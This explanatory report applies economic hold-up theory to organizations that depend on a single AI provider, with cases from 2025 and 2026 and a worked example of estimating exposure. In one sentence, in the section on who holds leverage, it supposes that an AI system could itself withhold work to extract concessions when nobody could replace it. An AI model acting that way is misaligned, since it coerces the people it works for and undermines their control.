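# Hold-up risk when organizations depend on a single irreplaceable AI system

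## What hold-up is and how an AI system becomes hard to replace

Hold-up occurs when one trading partner has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere and the other uses this to force better terms. The tactic can work because walking away would cost the investor more than giving in. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s, with examples from printing and car making.

The same thing can happen to a company or government department that builds essential work around a single artificial intelligence (AI) system. Staff write instructions that suit one model, engineers connect it to the organization's records, and the people who used to do the work by hand move to other jobs. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, may have faced real competition when the customer signed. A year or two later, leaving is slow and expensive, so the provider (or whoever has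 power over it) can ask for things the customer would have refused at the start.

### How a hold-up unfolds

Hold-up begins with a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much more with one partner than with any other. Circumstances then change in a way the contract does not settle. Economists call such a contract incomplete. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) says that all complex contracts are incomplete because the people who write them cannot foresee everything. Finally, the partner demands new terms, and the investor must weigh them against what it would lose by abandoning its investment.

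*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer only slightly more than $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting.

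The $2,000 difference between the two figures is the appropriable quasi-rent, which is the asset's value with the present partner minus its value with the next best one. The second publisher's offer is the owner's outside option, the best it can get if the relationship ends, and it limits what the first publisher can take. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere and earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so the amount at risk would be $3,000.

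Suppose the owner foresees this before buying the press. A rate of $3,500 a day would cover the running costs but only half of the $4,000, so the owner does not buy, and the publisher loses a service it would have been willing to pay for in full. This underinvestment is why economists treat hold-up as a waste and not just a transfer from one firm to another. Milder responses to the risk also waste money. Klein and colleagues point out that firms that fear hold-up choose less specialized equipment, carry bigger stocks and maintain standby facilities they would not otherwise want.

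People may not look far enough ahead to avoid hold-up. In a laboratory experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011, a seller could pay 8 euros to raise an item's value to one buyer from 10 euros to 22, after which the buyer named the price. A seller who reasons backward from the buyer's last move never pays the 8 euros, yet sellers without a contract to protect them paid it in 22 of 53 pairs. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, had AI agents play the same game with instructions to maximize profit, and no seller invested in any of the 288 games without a contract. Both experiments used one-off deals, so they did not test the effect of reputation. Still, the human result suggests that many organizations will put money into a relationship without protection, and that this exposure is at least as likely a problem as excessive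 caution.

### The original arguments

Klein and colleagues tried to explain why firms buy some inputs from other firms and make others themselves. They argued that as assets become more specialized, the cost of policing a contract rises faster than the cost of putting both sides under one owner. They also applied this argument to General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body.

Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not. A book can come out a few weeks late and be printed anywhere in the country, but a newspaper needs a nearby press that same night. A buyer's exposure to hold-up therefore depends on how long it can wait as well as on how much it has spent.

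They also saw that the press owner could exploit the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available would suffer large losses from even a short stoppage, so the owner could demand more than $5,500. The owner could do this without admitting that it was breaking the deal, by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs that the publisher would struggle to disprove in court. A threat to remove the press would be credible even if removal were plainly illegal, because the newspaper would suffer the damage long before a court ruled. A customer of an AI provider is usually in the publisher's position.

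Oliver Williamson reached similar conclusions by studying what happens to competition after a contract is signed. *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) described the opportunism that becomes possible when few alternative partners remain. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) calls this change in competition the "fundamental transformation". Many qualified bidders may compete for the original contract, but if the winner and the buyer then invest in working with each other, the losing bidders can no longer match the winner at renewal. Renewal becomes a negotiation between two parties who need each other.

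In Williamson's account, hold-up becomes possible when limited foresight and opportunism meet an investment that has no good alternative use. Specificity alone is not enough, because people with perfect foresight could write a contract for every event, and people who could rely on each other's honesty could promise to share information and act fairly, then fill the gaps as they went along. The theory requires only that some people cheat some of the time and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand.

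Williamson warns that hold-up risk depends on whether an organization could use what it paid for elsewhere, which the accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs doesn't show. A general-purpose truck is a fixed cost but is easy to redeploy. Wages spent training staff in one firm's methods are a variable cost, yet much of that money can't be recovered. Work on AI systems consists largely of costs like these training wages, so a balance sheet is a poor guide to how exposed an organization has become.

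Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article began this line of research, was never persuaded that hold-up mattered much. In *The "Hold-Up" Problem in Vertically-Related Industries*, Caffarra, Kalmus and colleagues (2015) recount that he asked American managers about it in 1932 and concluded that ordinary contracts could usually deal with it. They reviewed airports, ports, submarine cables and other industries, and agreed with Coase. Their general conclusion deserves some caution because the broadcaster Sky commissioned the review for a dispute over splitting up the telecoms company BT, which argued against the split by citing fear of hold-up. But they identify useful conditions under which hold-up is worse, such as when a party sinks most of its costs before it has an enforceable agreement, or milder, such as when both sides have invested or expect to go on dealing with each other.

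### What ties an organization to one AI system

Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves to another use or partner. Williamson distinguished physical, site, human and dedicated forms of it in 1985, and added brand-name capital and timing in his 2009 lecture. All of these have counterparts in organizations that rely on AI.

The book's example of physical specificity is a specialized die, a tool that shapes one particular component. For an AI customer, the equivalents are its prompts (the written instructions it gives the model), the tests it uses to check the model's work, and any versions of the model it has trained further on its own examples (fine-tuning). *The Hidden Switching Costs of LLM Vendor Lock-In* (Pan, 2026) describes prompts written around one model's formatting quirks and tests calibrated to what one model refuses to do. Each model also converts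 documents into numbers in its own way, so a search index built with one model won't work with another. Pan estimates that software that can send the same request to any provider handles about 20% of the cost of switching, though this is one engineer's estimate. Many teams use such software and believe that it protects them.

Experiments on prompts give more moderate results. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts derived from a model's own reasoning raised its score by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for prompts derived from other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to a different model improved results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% on a test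 of whether one statement follows from another.

Prompts are therefore only partly specific to one model. An organization that changes models keeps some of the benefit on some tasks and can probably regain much of the rest by tuning again, so it mainly stands to lose the cost and delay of redoing the work. However, these tasks all had a known right answer. A bank that has to show that its new system refuses the same requests as the old one has more to redo than these tasks required.

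Fine-tuned versions of a model are harder to move to another provider. Williamson's solution for dies was for the buyer to own them, so it could take them to another manufacturer. A customer that has fine-tuned a provider's model can keep its training examples, but the changes to the model's parameters fit only that model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) covers a related asset, "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers that developers train in place of words to adapt a model to each user. Soft prompts become incompatible when the underlying model is replaced by one with a different internal structure. The paper's method trains a small translator between the two models, so soft prompts can be moved, but only with this extra training.

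More assets become specific to an AI system when it works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with other software. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that becomes useful only after a developer has built connections to suppliers, routines for handling exceptions, permission settings and a history of completed tasks. Much of the code might run elsewhere, but the credentials, track record and access to other agents depend on the platform. Xie's mathematical model yields the classic result that developers who expect the platform to raise its fees later will build less, and that the platform therefore loses part of its future business.

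Common technical standards for connecting agents to tools solve only part of this problem. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) consider firms that sell specialized AI products, such as tools for law or accounting, through another company's general-purpose agent. The company that controls the agent can change which tools it tries first without altering any contract. It can also close the channel, as OpenAI did when it ended the plugin program through which firms such as Wolfram had offered their tools in 2023. Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a burden on the customers of such systems that they call rule debt, in which business rules drift out of governed software and into prompts and agent instructions, where somebody has to maintain them. A rule that exists only in a prompt is also easy to lose when a customer switches to another system.

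*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes, however, that firms increasingly place a routing layer between their applications and the models, which may make switching cheaper over time. Dependence remains strongest where a product relies on a feature specific to one model, such as its fine-tuning process or how much text it can take in at once.

Site specificity originally referred to plants built side by side to save on transport and inventory, which neither owner could then move. Large stores of data have a similar effect, because it is easier to bring a new application to the data than to move the data. Security approvals also fit this category, though less neatly, because a reviewer approves a particular system in a particular environment, and even a very similar replacement needs its own review.

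Human specificity is the form organizations are most likely to overlook, because it hardly exists when they sign the contract. Williamson's example of specificity that develops during a contract is learning by doing. Staff learn where a model tends to go wrong, how to phrase requests and which answers to check. Only some of that knowledge would apply to other models.

An organization can also become dependent by losing the ability to do the work by hand. This happens more because it stops investing in the alternative than because it invests in the provider. The appropriable quasi-rent is the value of the present option minus the value of the next best one, so it grows when the alternative gets worse as well as when the present option gets better. An organization that has done no tuning and could move its prompts tomorrow may still be badly exposed if nobody on its staff remembers how to process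 a claim.

Conditions in the wider market can have the same effect. Lewin-Solomons (2004), in *Market-induced Asset Specificity*, observes that suppliers often feel vulnerable to hold-up even when their investments are generic, and looks for the explanation in the market around the contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) raises an AI version of the problem. A customer can stop using AI or switch providers, but switching may be impractical if other providers lack the computing capacity to take on a new customer.

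Dedicated assets are capacity that a supplier builds for one buyer, such as a data center for a single large customer. In this case, the provider is the one exposed to hold-up. Brand-name specificity would arise if a firm advertised its product as running on a particular model. Timing matters for a bank as it did for the newspaper, because the bank cannot suspend its fraud checks for a week while it tries out a replacement, though it could delay an annual report.

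Specific investment can still be worthwhile despite the risk of hold-up. Williamson treats specificity as partly a design choice, since a firm can usually pick a more general design and accept somewhat worse performance. Harada (2026), in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, models firms that keep investing without full protection until what they have learned becomes useful well beyond the original partner. For example, a team that has learned to test one AI model thoroughly is better at testing the next. Whether such gains outweigh the risk depends on how much of the learning carries over, which the prompt experiments suggest varies a good deal from task to task.

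### Outages, market power and rising costs

An outage can do as much damage as a hold-up, but in an outage nobody is demanding anything, and the provider normally loses money too. The two are easy to confuse because the prospect of an interruption gives a hold-up demand its force. They can also be hard to tell apart from outside, since a supplier that wants better terms may blame technical trouble, like the press owner with its alleged breakdowns.

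Hold-up also differs from ordinary market power. A monopolist can charge new and existing customers a high price because rivals cannot enter the market, but hold-up can occur even when they can. Klein and colleagues argue that an appropriable quasi-rent can exist under free and open competition, because it comes from the cost of moving an installed asset. *The Inference Bottleneck* makes a similar point about current AI markets, where tooling built for one model can leave a customer dependent on a single provider even though several compete. Monopoly can also exist without hold-up. If only one company sold a certain kind of model but customers could drop it at no cost, the company would earn a monopoly rent but could not hold anyone up.

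One practical test for hold-up is to compare a customer's terms with those the provider would offer a similar customer that had not yet built anything. If the newcomer would get clearly better terms, the difference probably reflects the older customer's sunk investment. The test is less useful when a provider raises list prices for everyone, which is a realistic case. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that alliances such as Microsoft and OpenAI's price aggressively while business customers are choosing suppliers, and that switching costs will later shield those alliances from competition.

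A later price increase could then be only partly hold-up. The part that covers the real cost of running the model is not hold-up, even if it is painful and the customer should have seen it coming. Hold-up is any increase beyond that which customers accept only because leaving is expensive. Outsiders will often find it hard to separate the two parts because they rarely know the provider's costs. Changes other than price can be just as hard to classify. Xie points out that a platform may have good reasons to change its terms after developers have invested, for instance because a tool has become unsafe or an agent has stopped working properly, and a contract that froze every term would block those changes too.

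### Who can hold the leverage

The provider is the most obvious party that could exploit a customer's dependence. It can raise its price, or it can leave the price unchanged and still tighten usage limits, retire a model, restrict access to data or favor its own competing product. A reseller may have similar power. Many organizations reach a model through a cloud company or a software firm, which can change its own terms or pass on demands from the provider. The customer may have no direct contract with the provider.

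A state with power over the provider can also have leverage over the customer. It can order the provider to stop serving a customer or a whole country, or threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to the contract. The provider may then be unable to keep supplying the system even if it wants to. Klein and colleagues described a version of this problem in countries where investors could not count on the government to respect property rights, and thought its effect on private investment was obvious.

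The customer can also have leverage. In the printing example, the buyer uses it against the owner of the press, and a provider that has built capacity for one very large client is vulnerable in the same way. More speculatively, the AI system itself could have leverage, but only if it could withhold work to get something and no person or other system could take over the job.

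## Cases in 2025 and 2026 where access to an AI model was cut or its terms disputed

The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually well documented because it went to two federal courts. The other three cases are smaller. One began with an export-control order, and two involve coding tools that lost a supplier after one of the supplier's competitors bought them or planned to buy them.

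### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, ran Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defense contractors also built Claude into their own products. Anthropic made its own investments, including 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

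Claude became the only frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called this reliance a mistake. He thought it would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the chosen model might have fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

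Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the department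 move to another vendor. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, any other agency or anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which seems to conflict with Michael's later remark about relying on a single model.

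Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

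### How long the move away from Claude took

Some civilian agencies cut access almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services was also disabling Claude, and on March 2 officials there told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That work is more useful if done before a shutdown. Blocking access is much quicker than replacing what people did with it, so these dates are weak evidence of how hard it was to switch. One of Anthropic's commercial partners did finish moving its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

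The Pentagon needed much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer gave components 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Vincent reports that on September 10 Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military intelligence software made by Palantir, had moved months earlier.

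By the Pentagon's own account, six months was not quite enough for the migration, even with a presidential order. The 90% figure also calls for caution, because Michael did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the remaining tenth could easily include the systems that are hardest to move. A federal court had suspended part of the ban on March 26 but left the department free to change providers, so the litigation does not obviously explain the delay.

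OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By September, Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as replacements for Claude. Both had also recently become available on GenAI.mil. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

An anonymous official told Vincent that he got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This is the only direct comparison of the models' quality in Vincent's article. But the official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not show that the new models were worse.

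### The two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the challenges to them went to different courts. The older one, a defense procurement law, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the use of this law in the Northern District of California. Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

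Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case on August 27. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, after Hegseth had already announced the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She read the procurement law as addressing covert acts and hacks, not an openly stated position on contract terms.

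Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to change vendors. She noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude under its ordinary purchasing powers and that Anthropic was willing to help.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled two to one against Anthropic on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both judges had raised concerns at a hearing in May. Katsas worried that the model might still be unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

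Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies ill intent. The majority disagreed and read "manipulate" neutrally, as roughly to arrange or control something skillfully. On that reading, the law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes and criticizes this reasoning. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

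Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable is a certain source of manipulation.

The differences in wording explain part of the split between the courts, since the older law requires an adversary, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found a violation, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had complied with both the Constitution and the 2018 law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November.

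Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument for a rehearing: the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon will know that they could lose more than the contract by insisting on a usage limit. Economic theory predicts that some will invest less in products that only the Pentagon can use. Others may accept "all lawful uses" from the start, and the Pentagon would then lose nothing by the ruling.

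### Which side was holding up the other?

The Pentagon's supporters see Anthropic as the party with the power. The Pentagon had built classified work around one model and could not replace it quickly. When it wanted to use the model more widely, it needed Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic refused.

Beyond the refusal, Michael alleged that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

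Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a mission-critical AI vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He had earlier filed a brief on the government's side. His concern is reasonable even if Anthropic never meant to exploit its position, because a commander who might need permission halfway through an operation has to plan for not getting it.

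But Anthropic was not using the Pentagon's dependence to ask for better terms. The two prohibitions had applied since the Pentagon started using Claude, the companies that supplied the model had agreed to them, and Anthropic had loosened its conditions over time.

A copy of Claude running on the Pentagon's systems does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company might disable the model during a military operation. The government's lawyers later abandoned that argument and focused on the possibility that Anthropic would sabotage a future version.

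Anthropic did have some leverage through future versions. If talks broke down, the Pentagon might have kept running the copy it had, but Michael himself said that the leading model changes every month or even every week. Without updates, that copy would soon have been much worse than what other armed forces could buy. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that Anthropic threatened to withhold an upgrade to get its way, and the company's offers to help with a transition suggest that it didn't.

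Anthropic's supporters think the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to rewrite agreed terms. By early 2026 Anthropic had obtained its clearances and built specialized models for national security customers, and much of that investment would be worth less with other customers. The Pentagon then demanded different terms and gave Anthropic three days to accept them. This resembles the printing example, in which a publisher cuts the price it pays once the press is installed.

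The resemblance is limited because the threatened loss was much larger than the investment. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated that a full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Much of that risk came from the order to contractors, who would have had to give up Claude even for unrelated work. No private customer could make that threat, however much its supplier had invested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar legal distinction, finding that the government had used its sovereign powers as well as its powers as a party to a contract.

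On balance, the evidence fits the second account better, because the Pentagon, as the buyer, changed its terms and backed the change with threats. But little of this was hold-up in the strict sense. If the Pentagon had threatened only to take its business elsewhere, Anthropic would have risked no more than the appropriable quasi-rent. The Pentagon's other threats were government coercion, which would have worked just as well against a company with no sunk investment. In any case, the demand failed because Anthropic preferred to lose the customer.

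The Pentagon was probably most exposed after it announced that it was leaving Anthropic. Hegseth's order still required the company to supply Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the department was contradicting itself by relying on the company while forbidding other contractors to use it. A supplier with nothing left to lose might have charged heavily for its help. Trump seems to have anticipated this, because his announcement threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. An ordinary company leaving its provider cannot protect itself that way.

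### An export-control order that stopped two models

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Export controls normally restrict who abroad may receive a technology, but in this case every customer lost access, including American ones. Legion LegalTech sued over the episode.

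Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use only three days earlier. Few customers could have tuned many prompts or retrained many staff in that time, so they had probably invested little that was specific to the new model. A customer that had tried Fable 5 while keeping its work on an older model could carry on much as before, but one that had moved essential work to it on the first day and dismantled the old arrangement was in more trouble. If the same order had come a year after the release, far more organizations would have been in that kind of trouble.

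The shutdown was an interruption rather than a hold-up, because neither Anthropic nor the government was using it to get a higher price or different terms from Anthropic's customers, and the customers had nothing to offer that would restore service. It would have been closer to a hold-up if officials had restored access only to customers who made concessions.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf and Cursor are AI-assisted programs for writing software. Both offered subscribers models made by companies that also sell their own coding tools, so their suppliers are also their competitors.

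In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

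Windsurf had designed features around Claude and sold subscriptions to developers who expected to use it. The subscriptions may have been the bigger problem, since developers who prefer Claude can quickly switch to another coding tool. Windsurf could keep operating, but with a less convenient product. It found some capacity through other companies that host Claude, promoted Google's Gemini at a discount and let subscribers connect their own Anthropic accounts.

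OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan, and another AI coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. On July 14, Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models, about six weeks after losing it over the OpenAI deal.

Anthropic clearly had leverage over Windsurf, and the short notice added to it. But Anthropic chose not to supply a company that it expected a rival to own, and did not offer to continue at a higher price or on stricter terms. Economists would call this a refusal to deal rather than hold-up. The difference matters for how customers prepare, because a customer facing hold-up can at least pay to keep the service while it looks for a replacement, and Windsurf was not offered that option.

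### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, acquired it. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor, and proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which was 76 days away. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership, and that OpenAI was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

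The company also decided not to provide Cursor with any future models, and OpenAI's next model, Astra, was already on the way. Cursor could keep selling OpenAI's existing models until November, but its product would start to fall behind its competitors' once Astra came out. In a market where developers switch to the best model, the useful notice period may have been much shorter than 76 days.

OpenAI said it left because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI is also a direct competitor of SpaceX, which makes Grok, and sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to leave as well as a contractual one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much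 each reason counted.

Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that developers would not necessarily lose OpenAI's models in Cursor, because they can connect personal OpenAI accounts. However, several of Cursor's more convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies. Developers who relied on those features every day would have to change how they work, switch to another company's model within Cursor, or leave Cursor.

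None of these developers was party to the contract that OpenAI canceled. They had invested in Cursor, and many had probably never considered who might buy it or what OpenAI was entitled to do if someone did. Their exposure came from Cursor's decision to sell and OpenAI's decision to cancel in response.

Like the Windsurf case, this was not hold-up in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not ask for better terms. The contract also left less of a gap to exploit, because the parties had foreseen a change of ownership and agreed how OpenAI could respond. A right to cancel can still be used to bargain, but OpenAI announced that it was leaving and did not offer to stay for a higher price.

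### The four cases compared

| Case | Main sunk investment | Who gained leverage | Notice | Replacement | Strict hold-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Claude in classified systems; Anthropic's clearances and specialized models | Both sides, but mainly the government through its wider powers | 3 days to accept new terms; 180 days to remove Claude | About 90% complete after six months, by the Pentagon's account | In small part, by the buyer |
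| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Probably little, as Fable 5 was three days old | The US government | Depended on a government order, not on customers' contracts | Access returned after nearly three weeks | No, an interruption |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Nearly four years of work with OpenAI's models; developers' routines | OpenAI, once SpaceX had bought Cursor | 76 days, without new models | Other models, or a developer's own OpenAI account for some features | No, a cancellation under the contract |
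| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Features and subscriptions that relied on Claude | Anthropic | Less than 5 days | Partial substitutes at once; full access after about six weeks | No, a refusal to deal |

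## Measuring how much a supplier could demand

The most a provider can demand from an existing customer is what the customer would lose by moving to its next best option. An organization can estimate this loss before any dispute, but few know enough about their own systems to do it well. Only 9% of the 1,000 executives surveyed in early 2026 for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* said they had an excellent understanding of their dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure.

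### The procedure

The first step is to list the processes that would stop if the system disappeared. ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration*, a guide for organizations that run AI systems, recommends asking what would happen after four hours, 24 hours and a week without the provider.

ThinkTech also recommends calculating the share of AI work that goes to one provider, and treats anything above 70% as too much. This share is easy to measure but can mislead, because it doesn't reflect how important the work is. A firm that sends 95% of its requests to one provider has little to fear if most of them are for drafting emails, while an insurer that sends only 10% might be unable to pay claims without that provider.

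Next, the organization identifies the model, provider and cloud that each process on the list depends on, since two systems that look separate may share a cloud. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* lists other ties to look for, including code written for one provider's interface, fees for moving data out of a cloud, proprietary testing tools and multi-year contracts.

The organization then names its next best alternative for each process, which could be another model, older software, doing the work by hand or dropping the process. The organization must be able to use the alternative in practice, which rules out many models that do well on public tests.

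The organization runs a trial migration to find out what moving would involve. It moves one real process to the alternative, records the staff time and elapsed time, and compares the results with those of the present system. It can then use those figures to work out the difference in value between staying and leaving.

### An insurer's exposure

A hypothetical insurer pays $6 million a year for an AI system that yields $30 million a year in savings and extra business. The next best model would yield $26 million a year for the same fee. Switching would cost $9 million and leave the insurer with no system for six months. The table compares staying with switching over two years, without discounting.

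| Over two years | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the system's work | $60m | $39m |
| Fees | −$12m | −$9m |
| Moving costs | None | −$9m |
| Total | $48m | $21m |

The provider could therefore demand up to $27 million more before the insurer would be better off leaving. Of this, $8 million reflects the better model, which is worth an extra $4 million a year. Another $9 million is the cost of moving, and the remaining $10 million is what the insurer would lose by having no system for half a year.

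Only the last two amounts, $19 million in total, come from lock-in. A new customer would face setup work whichever model it chose, so the provider could charge it only up to $8 million extra for the better model.

Spread over two years, the full $27 million would raise the annual fee from $6 million to $19.5 million. ThinkTech suggests modeling what would happen if the price doubled or rose fivefold. The insurer would be better off paying if the fee doubled, which would add $12 million over the two years, but better off leaving if it rose fivefold, which would add $48 million.

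The $27 million is a ceiling, and the provider may never ask for anything. The expected loss is $27 million multiplied by the chance of a demand and by the share of the $27 million that the provider would win. If the insurer puts the chance at 20% over the two years and expects to concede half, the expected loss is $2.7 million. The share depends partly on how much the provider needs the insurer's business, and a provider with spare computing capacity needs it more than one that is short of capacity.

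The chance of a demand is the hardest number to estimate, because there have been few well-documented disputes and most of them were not about price. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure. With the same even split, a 5% chance gives an expected loss of about $0.7 million and a 40% chance gives $5.4 million. The expected loss is also of little use in judging whether the insurer could survive the worst case.

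If the insurer gets enough notice to keep the old system running during the six months it needs to move, leaving is worth $33 million, and the most the provider could demand falls to $15 million. The Pentagon had this kind of overlap when it phased out Claude, while Windsurf had less than five days' notice.

An organization that keeps its provider may still have to pay to move to a new model version. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that four major developers stopped serving a model version after a median of 16 months. The insurer will therefore probably have to test a new version during the two years even if it stays with its provider. If that costs $3 million, and a replacement from another provider would stay available until the end of the period, the ceiling falls from $27 million to $24 million.

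### A trial migration in practice

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model that was about to be withdrawn. The model used company documents to answer questions in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to replace models in this way about once a year.

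Eleven models passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Verint then ruled out two OpenAI models that could not reliably produce answers in the format the product needed, three others that were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. Of the remaining five, only Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was available in every region, but it could not process files. Verint chose it for most of the work and added an Amazon model for files.

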